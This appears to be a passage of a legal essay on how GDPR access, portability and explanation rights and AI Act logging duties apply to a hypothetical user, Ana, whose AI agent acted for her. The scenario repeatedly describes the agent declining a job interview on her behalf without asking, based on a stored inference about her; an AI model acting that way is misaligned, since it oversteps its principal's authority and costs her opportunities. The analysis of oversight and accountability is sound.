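| Current law, after *Brillen Rottler* | The person has an abusive intention, such as engineering a claim for compensation | That intention, in the light of all the circumstances |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | The person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data" | Reasonable grounds to believe that the request is excessive |
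| Council draft, June 2026 | The controller can demonstrate an abusive intention | Apparently the full burden, in the light of all the circumstances |

The Commission's version would be worse for Ana because her provider could say that she wants to repair her job prospects rather than protect her data. The Commission also proposed a recital under which overly broad and undifferentiated requests count as excessive. Ana's request is broad because she doesn't know what she has missed. If she had to name the recruiter, she could never have discovered the refusal through an access request.

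Commentators disagree about how much the proposal would change. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative because the controller would still have to show that a request was unfounded or excessive, though it notes that the proposal aims to make this easier to show. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for requests by claiming that they are abusive.

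*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec. They examined how four workplace cases that had ended in regulatory enforcement or a successful claim might have gone under the proposed amendments. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the platform's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the rival platform Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and information about some automated decisions.

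The researchers conclude that workers would find such results harder to obtain, because a company could argue that the workers were really gathering evidence for a dispute. A thought experiment can identify the company's possible arguments, but not how often judges would accept them. Still, Ana is in much the same position as the drivers, because the company she may want to challenge holds most of the evidence.

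The Council's June draft stays much closer to the case law. Under it, controllers must give reasons for refusing a request, and repeated requests aren't automatically excessive. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working note from earlier that month, the presidency had resisted some governments' calls for the "reasonable grounds" standard. It argued that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights and didn't match the Court's latest decisions. However, the draft's examples of abuse include a request made with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure, which a provider already in a dispute with a user might cite to refuse access.

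The Council's agreed text, document ST 14756/26, may differ from the June draft in its wording on access. The Council took the item off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported a further compromise text dated 3 September. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026).

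One part of the October position does help users. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow for organizations that can't identify the person. Ana's provider knows who she is, so the narrower definition would have made little difference to her main request. It might have mattered if she had asked a tool company that knew her only by a random number.

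Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related ePrivacy rules for its *Ranking* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. Until an agreed text takes effect, the current Article 12(5) applies to any request Ana makes.

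### What people actually receive

The files that users donated to the ChatGPT memory study by Dash and colleagues give some idea of what a request produces. The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. The study covers 80 of them, 27 in the United States and most of the others in Germany, Italy, France and Spain.

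The files contained each person's messages and ChatGPT's replies, with identifiers, creation times and the name of the model used. They also listed shared conversations and any ratings the user had given. The conversation file included messages to and from ChatGPT's internal tools, so users who request their data can see at least some tool calls. That is encouraging for Ana, since an agent does most of its work through tool calls.

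Memory entries are hard to find in the files. Of the 80 participants, 65 had entries, about 32 each. The entries were spread over 1,058 conversations with 22,971 exchanges, and about one exchange in eleven led to a memory. Someone with programming experience could search for the entries as the researchers did, but most users would have a long file and no obvious place to start.

Dash and colleagues classed 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning that they recorded the person's emotions, desires, beliefs or other mental states. One entry described a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. An assistant with that entry in its memory might handle a recruiter's message quite differently, so the user might want to know it is there. About 35% of the participants had health information in their entries. These figures are approximate because, on a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o's labels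 for personal and sensitive data matched those of the human annotators 74% of the time on average.

The study doesn't show whether OpenAI gave people everything Article 15 requires, because the researchers could not see what the company held internally. A third of the participants lived in the United States, where people generally have no GDPR rights against an American company. They still got their files, so the files were probably the standard download available to any user rather than individual replies to legal demands. A user who wants named recipients, or the dates and purposes of file accesses, may have to write to the company separately. The participants donated chatbot conversations, so it is unclear how much of an always-on agent's browser activity, screenshots or working notes such a download would include.

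### What portability adds

Ana can also use Article 20, the right to data portability. It entitles her to receive the personal data she has provided to a controller in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The right applies to automated processing based on consent or a contract, which should cover most of what a consumer assistant does.

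The gain is mainly in the format, since a provider could arguably satisfy Article 15 with a long PDF. With a machine-readable file, Ana could sort entries by date, or give the file to a different assistant and ask it to list every message sent in her name. She could also take her history to another provider.

But Article 20 covers only data that the person "provided". Guidelines issued by European regulators in 2017 interpret this to include data that a service observes while someone uses it, such as an activity log, but not what the service infers. Ana's instructions and uploaded files qualify. The line about her job qualifies if she said it, but probably not if the model inferred it. The agent's tool calls fit neither category well, because they record what software did for her rather than what she did. A cautious provider might leave them out of the portable file and include them only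 in the Article 15 copy, where they would be hardest to sort.

### Data about Ana and acts done for her

Most of what the assistant did for Ana left personal data about her somewhere, so she could in principle obtain most of that data. A dentist's patient can also get every entry in their file, and those entries are organized by treatment because dentists need to know what they did last time. But Ana's provider may have organized her data by account, session and software component, and Article 15 doesn't oblige it to reorganize the data into a list of what the assistant did.

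Some of the assistant's acts may also produce little personal data about Ana. Suppose it had booked a plumber in her mother's name and for her mother's address. Ana could see her own instruction and the fact that someone had used her account. But the booking itself is mostly data about her mother and the plumber, so the provider could have grounds to withhold parts of it. A human agent would ordinarily include the booking when accounting to Ana for what they had done.

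Article 15 also does not require the reply to distinguish what Ana approved from what the assistant did under a general instruction, though a copy would include her approval of the insurance payment if the provider had stored it. Diene's spreadsheet had to record that distinction for every payment.

Ana also has to request her data. The German duty to report necessary news would have required a human agent to tell her about the recruiter without being asked. She received nothing under Article 15 on day 190, and she sent her request on day 241 only because a friend mentioned the interview. If all goes well, she will receive the refusal in one file, the stored line about her job in another, and the time the assistant opened the recruiter's message in a third, and she will have to work out for herself that they are connected.

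## Who must keep the record, for how long, and whose data is in it

Article 15 helps Ana only if she sends her request to a controller that still has the data. With a hosted assistant, she knows which company to ask, but not how much of the data it has deleted. If her employer supplies the assistant, or several companies' agents share the work, she may struggle to work out which company to ask.

### Who the controller is in four set-ups

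An AI agent can't itself be the controller. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* rejects treating agents as legal entities and holds organizations responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* summarizes a study by Professor Beduschi, who also regards agents as sophisticated tools that people or companies deploy.

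| Set-up | Usual controller | Whom Ana would ask for the record |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistant hosted by its provider | The provider | The provider |
| Assistant supplied by her employer | The employer, with the provider as its processor | The employer |
| Open-source agent on her own computer | Nobody, for her private use of it | Nobody, since the log is on her computer; outside services for their own copies |
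| Chain of agents from several companies | Each company that decides why and how it uses the data, sometimes jointly with others | The company she signed up with, then the rest |

It is hard to see a consumer provider as merely following Ana's instructions, because it chooses the model, decides what goes into memory and sets the deletion dates. The provider might still argue that Ana is the controller, since she sets the goals and it only carries them out. That would leave her with no controller to ask for her data, because the GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do in purely personal or household activities. However, its recitals say that it does apply to companies that provide the means for those activities. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* observes that regulators and courts tend to treat whoever is best placed to protect people's rights as the controller. Often that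 will be the developer, who can change the product for everyone.

The AEPD, the Spanish authority, wrote its guidance for organizations, so the guidance best fits the employer's assistant. When an organization buys a complete agent service for its own work, the AEPD treats the organization as the controller and the seller as its processor, so Ana would have to ask her employer for the record. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider that runs an agent for a business client needs a documented legal analysis of its own role. The seller can also become a controller for part of the data, for example if it uses employees' conversations to train its models for its own purposes.

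If Ana ran an open-source agent on her own laptop, the household exemption would cover her emails about the boiler and her trip to Porto. But the CJEU reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. If Ana used the same agent to run a small business, she would become a controller herself, and her customers could send her access requests.

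A user who runs the agent at home has the log without having to request it, but nobody is required to make sure the log exists. If the software records nothing, or her disk fails, she has no one to complain to. Many of these agents also send their text to a hosted model, so an outside company may have a copy of much of the trace.

Suppose Ana's hosted assistant had passed the Porto trip to a travel company's agent, which then dealt with a hotel's agent. The AEPD advises working out each company's role by asking what role it would have if people had done the job instead of agents. A service that only supplies opening hours, and can't link the question to a user, has no role under data protection law. A translation service that receives personal data to do part of the controller's work is a processor. A car rental agency that supplies billing details from its own records is a separate controller.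 The travel company and the hotel would probably be separate controllers too.

Bristows suggests that regulators may find many of the companies in such a chain to be joint controllers. That would help Ana, because Article 26 of the GDPR lets people exercise their rights against any joint controller. But joint control covers only the operations the companies decide on together. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held a retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data through Facebook's "Like" button and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Ana might therefore receive three partial records of one trip, with nothing to link their entries.

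She might not know that some of the companies exist. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts in a user's name, which would create relationships with new controllers.

### Where the regulators and researchers differ

The AEPD is fairly confident that existing categories can handle agents, provided that the controller documents every data flow and each company's role. The ICO is more cautious, and lists the allocation of roles along the supply chain among the new risks from agents. Their documents also differ in status, since the UK report is explicitly not guidance (Inside Global Tech, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, 2026). However, the UK report covers personal assistants like Ana's, which the Spanish document leaves out.

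Beduschi sees a difficulty in the GDPR's definition of a controller as whoever decides how to process the data, because an agent may select the methods and the order of the tasks. She still wouldn't call the agent a controller, but she expects long chains of responsibility to make access, portability and erasure harder. She thinks the GDPR is still the right baseline but needs support from documentation, audits and continuing oversight.

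An article in the National Law Review argues that the GDPR assumes a human decides in advance why data is processed and when it will be deleted, while agents make up their own intermediate steps. This is a good objection to privacy notices that promise to describe everything an agent will do. It is a weaker objection to a record, because software can log a step that nobody foresaw.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that treating the agent as the controller's instrument establishes who is responsible for the processing, but not whether the action was authorized, proportionate or reversible. Ana could know that her provider is responsible for the data used on day 190 and still not know whether anything she had said authorized the refusal.

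### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The GDPR doesn't require the provider to keep a log of every action. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI products, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must include events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organization using the system. The Act doesn't specify the fields for most systems. But if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, its logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

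Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains that each has to keep only the logs under its control. If an employer's systems recorded the approvals and the provider's recorded the tool calls, neither company would have to combine them into a complete record.

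Neither duty applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published nine days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already lawfully on the market at the relevant date don't have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. Providers often replace the models behind their assistants, so the effect of this exemption depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

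### Whether those duties would help Ana

Ana's errands don't seem to fit the high-risk list. The list covers systems that set prices for life and health insurance, but she was renewing a home policy. It also covers systems that employers use to select candidates, but her assistant was answering on the candidate's behalf.

However, the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and an assistant can do many things. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk classification just by describing the intended use narrowly.

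The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would make that difficult. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. On this reading, a company that advertised its assistant for every task at home and at work, including sorting job applications, would have a high-risk system. The logging duties would then apply to Ana's account even though she only used the assistant for errands. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the draft, so requiring Ana's approval for each action wouldn't change this.

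The guidelines aren't binding, even in their final form. A provider can also stay outside the category by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, and most sellers of consumer assistants probably will. So Ana probably can't rely on these duties.

Even if the Act's logging rules applied, they wouldn't entitle her to see the logs. The Act requires providers to give logs to regulators on a reasoned request, and its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 86 gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but not to the log. A provider could also comply by keeping a log of model versions and error codes that never mentioned the recruiter.

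The indirect benefit to Ana could still be large. The AI Act would give her provider a reason to keep a log that it might otherwise delete, and if the log contains her personal data, she can ask for that data under the GDPR.

Other countries combine these rules differently. The UK has its own version of the GDPR but no equivalent of the AI Act's logging duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act also makes the organization that deploys an agent responsible for the agent's processing. But the Act's right of access covers only a summary of the data and the processing, whereas the GDPR gives people a copy of their data. India's 2025 rules under the Act go further than the EU on retention by providing for organizations to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, largely so that the state can demand them.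 In India, Ana's record would be more likely to survive until day 241, but she would have a weaker right to see it.

### Reasons to keep the record and reasons to delete it

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes controllers responsible for following its principles and requires them to be able to demonstrate that they do. An agent's provider would struggle to show much about day 190 without a record of which files the agent opened and where it sent their contents. This duty is narrower than the accountability Bovens describes, because the provider has to show, mainly to a regulator, that it handled data properly, which it could do without justifying the refusal to Ana.

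The same article gives the provider reasons to delete data. Data minimization limits it to processing the data it needs for its purposes, and storage limitation lets it keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Neither principle sets a number of months. The ICO tells organizations not to give agents access to data just because it might be useful one day, and a regulator could object on the same grounds to a provider that kept every trace in case a user had a question.

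According to the AEPD, logs allow audits and discourage abuse, but they can also become a means of surveillance, leak, or end up as training data for models. Its recommendations seem to conflict at first. To make agents traceable, it recommends logging the information that all the reasoning processes handle and the sources and services they use, but it also recommends a "no log" policy for shared components such as the language model.

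The two recommendations are compatible if only Ana's provider keeps the text of the task, and the company running the model records just where a request came from and what type it was. Fewer companies would then have her doctor's letters, but her provider would still have to decide how long to keep its copy.

### Six months or everything

Suppose the provider adopts the AI Act's six-month minimum and deletes each entry after about 183 days. When Ana makes her request on day 241, the provider has already deleted the entries from before day 58, which cover about 170 of her 720 tasks.

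| Event | Day | Deleted around day | What the provider still has on day 241 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance renewal | 12 | 195 | Nothing from the task |
| Conversation that produced the line about her job | 30 at the latest | 213 at the latest | The stored line, without its source |
| Email to the landlord | 60 | 243 | The full trace, for two more days |
| Porto trip booked and cancelled | 118 and 131 | 301 and 314 | Both traces |
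| Refusal sent to the recruiter | 190 | 373 | The full trace |

Ana can still get the refusal, which is what she most wants. But if she asks why the assistant treated her as happy in her job, the provider can show her only the stored line, because it has deleted the conversation that would show whether she said so, and in what context. People who spoke to the ICO for its report expected a false item in an agent's memory to affect many later decisions, so the source of a stored line can matter long after the conversation ends.

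Ana's insurance policy runs until about day 377, but the provider deletes the trace on day 195, about halfway through the policy year. If the boiler floods the flat in month ten and the insurer disputes an answer on the application, the insurer will have its copy of the form, but Ana won't be able to show what she told the assistant to write or what it guessed. When an assistant enters into year-long contracts, its log should arguably be kept for at least as long as the contracts last.

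She could base an argument about the missing conversation on an older case, *Rijkeboer* (2009), in which a man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his data over the previous two years. The city had deleted the information about recipients after one year, though it kept his basic data for much longer. The CJEU held that such a rule doesn't strike a fair balance unless keeping the information for longer would be an excessive burden. The court was applying the directive that preceded the GDPR, and the case was about recipients rather than sources. Still, a provider that uses a memory for years but deletes the record of its origin after six months creates a similar imbalance, and one conversation is cheap to store.

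Article 18 of the GDPR also lets Ana stop a controller from deleting data it no longer needs if she needs the data for a legal claim. She could use this right on day 241 to preserve the landlord's email, which is due to be deleted two days later. The right doesn't help with an action she hasn't heard about, and she didn't hear about the interview for weeks.

Keeping everything would avoid these losses but create a file that few people would want to exist. Ana's 36 million tokens might include her bank's web pages, letters from her doctor and drafts she never sent. A thief who got into her mailbox would have to piece together her money, health, travel and career, but the traces would already connect them and add the model's guesses about her. The ICO lists this concentration of personal information as a risk of personal assistants. Much of the file would also be useless to her, such as repeated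 copies of an insurer's cookie notice.

Some parts of a trace should be kept longer than others, because they differ so much in value and risk. The AEPD recommends separate retention periods for different categories of data. For Ana, the provider could delete screenshots and page text after a few months unless she disputes something, and keep her instruction, her approval and the message or payment itself for as long as anyone could bring a claim about them. In Germany, the ordinary limitation period for contract claims is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the person learned of it. The provider could keep the source of a stored memory for as long as it keeps the memory. Some disputes would still depend on a screenshot that had been deleted, so the provider should at least tell Ana before it deletes one that belongs to a payment or a contract.

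### The other people in Ana's log

Ana's landlord never signed up for the assistant, but he has rights over some of the same entries. The provider holds his name, his address and his messages about the boiler. It may also hold a note the model wrote, such as "landlord tends to delay, mention legal duty", which is an opinion about him and so probably his personal data too. Ana's household exemption doesn't protect the provider, so the landlord could send it his own access request.

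He would first have to know that the provider had his data, and he may not, because a message sent from Ana's account may look as if she wrote it. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organization is handling their information and so can't exercise their rights.

If he did ask, the provider would have to search other people's accounts for him. His email address would help, but he may appear in some traces only as "the landlord". The provider would then have to separate his data from Ana's, which can be impossible when a single sentence is about both of them, such as "Tenant will withhold rent if landlord doesn't reply by Friday". Ana would have good reason to object if he received that sentence in the middle of their dispute.

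Article 15(4) deals with this conflict by providing that the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The provider can therefore hide parts of the entry from him, and parts of other entries from Ana, but can't use the limit as a general excuse for withholding data. In *FF v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, the CJEU called for a balance between the two sets of rights and told controllers to look for a way of supplying the data that respects both.

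The balance is easy for most of Ana's entries. The landlord sent his emails to her, so removing his name from her copy would protect nobody. The balance is harder for material she has never seen. If the assistant looked the landlord up online and found a news report about his divorce, the trace of her task contains the text of that report. Ana should learn that the assistant ran the search, since it did so on her behalf, but she doesn't need the article. The provider could give her the date, search terms and purpose, and leave out the result.

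The landlord might also ask the provider to erase his data, which would leave gaps in Ana's record. The provider could refuse where it needs the data for legal claims, but not simply because Ana would like a complete history. (Records built so that nobody can remove an entry make such requests harder to carry out.)

Ana could easily be the person whose data is in someone else's log. In one of the ICO's examples, a lettings company uses an agent to assess whether a prospective tenant is reliable, and the agent relies on incorrect information. If Ana were that tenant, she would want the same access that her own provider finds inconvenient to give her landlord.

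### When the employer holds the log

If Ana's employer had supplied the assistant, the employer's records would include the message in which the assistant turned down the recruiter. Her manager could then find out that another firm had approached her from the same log that would let Ana discover the lost interview.

The AEPD warns that memory, metadata and logs can together be used to build detailed profiles of employees' behavior. It also lists controls over employees, to prevent abuse and bias, among the benefits of traceable data. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict, and an employer can easily describe profiling as prevention. The AEPD suggests recording only what security and traceability require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. Pseudonyms give limited protection in a small team, where the contents of a task often reveal who gave the instruction.

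Most managers used to lack the time to read everyone's logs. The ICO now expects that organizations may need a separate monitoring system, or another agent, to read and interpret their agents' logs. That makes sense for catching an agent that exceeds its instructions, but the same system could also report which employees had received messages from recruiters.

Employers' access has legal limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of an employee's right to privacy after his employer read his messages on a work account. The national courts hadn't properly examined whether the company had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. The AI Act may add another limit, because its high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an organization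 that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on a provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that turned its office assistant into a tool for rating staff.

Customers can also have a claim on these logs. The AEPD notes that an employee's prompts can set off many operations on other people's data, and that a duly justified access request might cover them. If a bank's staff worked through agents, a customer like J.M. might therefore ask for the prompt that led an agent to open his file. The prompt would be better evidence of the purpose than a statement written years later, but the bank would have to consider the employee's rights before handing it over.

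### What happens when the provider fails

A retention promise is worth little if the company that made it goes out of business. 23andMe, which sold DNA tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' genetic data was among the assets it could sell. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued over the sale.

TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million in July 2025. It promised to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies and keep letting customers delete their data. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would break the bankrupt company's privacy policy, but a court can still approve such a sale after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman.

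A sale like this preserves the record. If Ana's provider were sold in the same way, the buyer would become the controller, and she could send her request to it instead. The buyer would get her chats, and may also get the agent's open connections to her mailbox and shopping accounts, so she would be wise to disconnect those before the transfer.

If nobody buys the company, the record may disappear. An insolvency administrator has little reason to keep paying for storage, and the GDPR doesn't require a failing company to send users their histories before it shuts down. Article 18 of the AI Act requires member states to ensure that authorities can still consult a failed provider's technical documentation, but it doesn't mention the logs.

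Business customers have somewhat better protection. Article 28 of the GDPR says a contract with a processor must require it to delete or return the personal data, as the customer chooses, when the service ends. Ana's employer could use such a clause to demand its logs, though a bankrupt supplier might be slow to comply. As a consumer, Ana has the standard terms and her right to request a copy, which works best while the company still has staff to answer her.

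## When the law gives a right to an explanation

In month eight, Ana asked her assistant what it had done for her and why. Even if the provider stays in business, keeps everything and sends her a complete copy, she may learn what it did but not why.

When Ana asks "Why did it turn down the interview?", she could mean three things. She may want to know what happened: the assistant opened the recruiter's message, looked up what it had stored about her job, and sent a refusal two minutes later. She may want to know how the assistant works in general, that is, how a model reads her mail together with stored facts about her and picks a next step. Or she may want to know why it declined this interview instead of accepting or checking with her. Logs can show what happened, and a help page can describe how the assistant works, but neither explains the choice. A company might still be tempted to send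 her the help page.

### Articles 22 and 15(1)(h)

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

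Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access, entitles people to know that such automated decision-making exists, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to learn its significance and envisaged consequences. Neither article expressly mentions an explanation of a decision already taken. Recital 71 does, but recitals aren't binding by themselves.

In their 2017 paper *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR entitled people to learn how a system worked in general, but not why it had reached a particular result. They pointed out that legislators had left explanations out of the binding text of Article 22, although an earlier draft from Parliament had included them. They also noted that Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of Articles 13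 and 14, which apply when a company collects data, usually before it has made any decision.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, with at least enough detail for that person to exercise their rights. They also doubted that explaining a system and explaining a decision were separate. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a complete description of the model and the input can work out each result.

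That works well for a credit score with ten factors, but much less well for Ana's assistant. A complete description of the assistant's model would be billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so given the same input, the assistant might refuse on one run and ask Ana a question on the next.

### When a score is already a decision

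A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The CJEU (2023) rejected that defence in *SCHUFA*. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

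The CJEU worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the details. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

The ruling's reach depends on how people use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it is not clear that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of the banks' behaviour. The outcome might be different if a lender gave the score little weight.

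### What the company has to explain

CK, an Austrian customer, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit.

In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had failed to provide meaningful information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, considered that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing more since the ruling. CK went back to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule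 over twelve months, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 largely settled the scholars' dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

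Even if the system is complex, the company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person should understand how the company used the data.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for another year. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed explanations of this kind with Chris Russell, soon after arguing that the GDPR gave no right to them.

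An AI agent's trace describes every step in detail. If Ana's provider sent her the whole trace from day 190, that would provide much of a copy of her data, but it wouldn't explain the refusal. A short explanation wouldn't replace the copy either, so she can ask for both.

The words "actually applied" mattered to CK because the score she had received didn't match the result. The CJEU held that, if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the company would have to explain how it had arrived at the rating that lost her the contract, and that a clear explanation of some other calculation would not be enough.

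The company had also argued that trade secrets justified withholding information. The Court ruled that a controller can't decide this itself. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally rules out access that would endanger a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen, the law has not been repealed, but Austrian authorities and courts must no longer apply it.

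Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies can reduce the risk of handing over secrets by preparing a simple explanation in advance. That is sensible, provided the explanation is true. Ana's provider would probably claim that its standing instructions to the model are secret. But if those instructions required the assistant to decline anything that conflicted with a stored preference, she would need to know at least that.

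### Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have rewritten Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* warns that this could make automated decisions easier to justify. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the rewrite and left Article 22 unchanged. If the Council's October position keeps that deletion, the rewrite could return only through negotiations with Parliament.

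### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a bank clerk refuses a loan after considering an AI rating along with many other factors, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act can still apply, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

The person has to ask the deployer, in this case the bank. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components in critical infrastructure.

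The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR should normally come first for fully automated decisions.

The starting date is not entirely clear, but on its wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the logging duties and the other main rules on Annex III systems, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates.

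However, Article 86 may apply to almost nothing until those rules take effect in December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions, so a deployer could argue that none of them is legally high-risk yet. The exemption for systems already on the market also appears to cover every system in commercial use today, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. Someone who asked a company for an Article 86 explanation this month could cite the general starting date, but probably little else, to support the request.

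### Three decisions that affect Ana

| Event | Is there a "decision"? | Is the effect significant? | Who must explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer's software rejects the application her assistant filed | Yes | Probably | The insurer, and perhaps a company that supplied a risk score |
| Her assistant declines the job interview | Arguably | Probably | The provider, if anyone |
| Her assistant picks a policy that costs €30 more | Arguably, if it bought the policy without asking | Probably not | Probably nobody |

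Suppose that after the boiler leak, Ana's assistant applied to a new home insurer, whose software rejected the application within seconds. Recital 71 gives a similar example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The effect would be more serious if her lease required insurance or other insurers asked about past refusals. The CJEU explained Article 15(1)(h) in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, which suggests that the sum needn't be large, though the court didn't rule on that point.

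The insurer would have to explain the rejection. If the insurer had drawn strongly on another company's risk score, Ana could ask that company for an explanation too. Article 86 wouldn't help her, because home insurance isn't on the high-risk list.

The insurer's explanation could expose a mistake by Ana's own assistant. Perhaps the insurer would have accepted her application if it had reported no previous water damage. The boiler had leaked without damaging anything, but the assistant found its own email to the landlord and ticked "yes". The insurer can explain what its software did with that answer, but not why the assistant gave it. Ana would have to ask the assistant's provider about that, and a court would have to extend *SCHUFA* quite far to treat one ticked box as a decision.

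The job interview is a harder case. No human reviewed the refusal, and Ana lost a chance at a new job. Recital 71 gives automated recruiting as an example of a significant effect, and the CJEU interprets "decision" broadly. The assistant also seems to have evaluated something personal about Ana, whether she was content at work.

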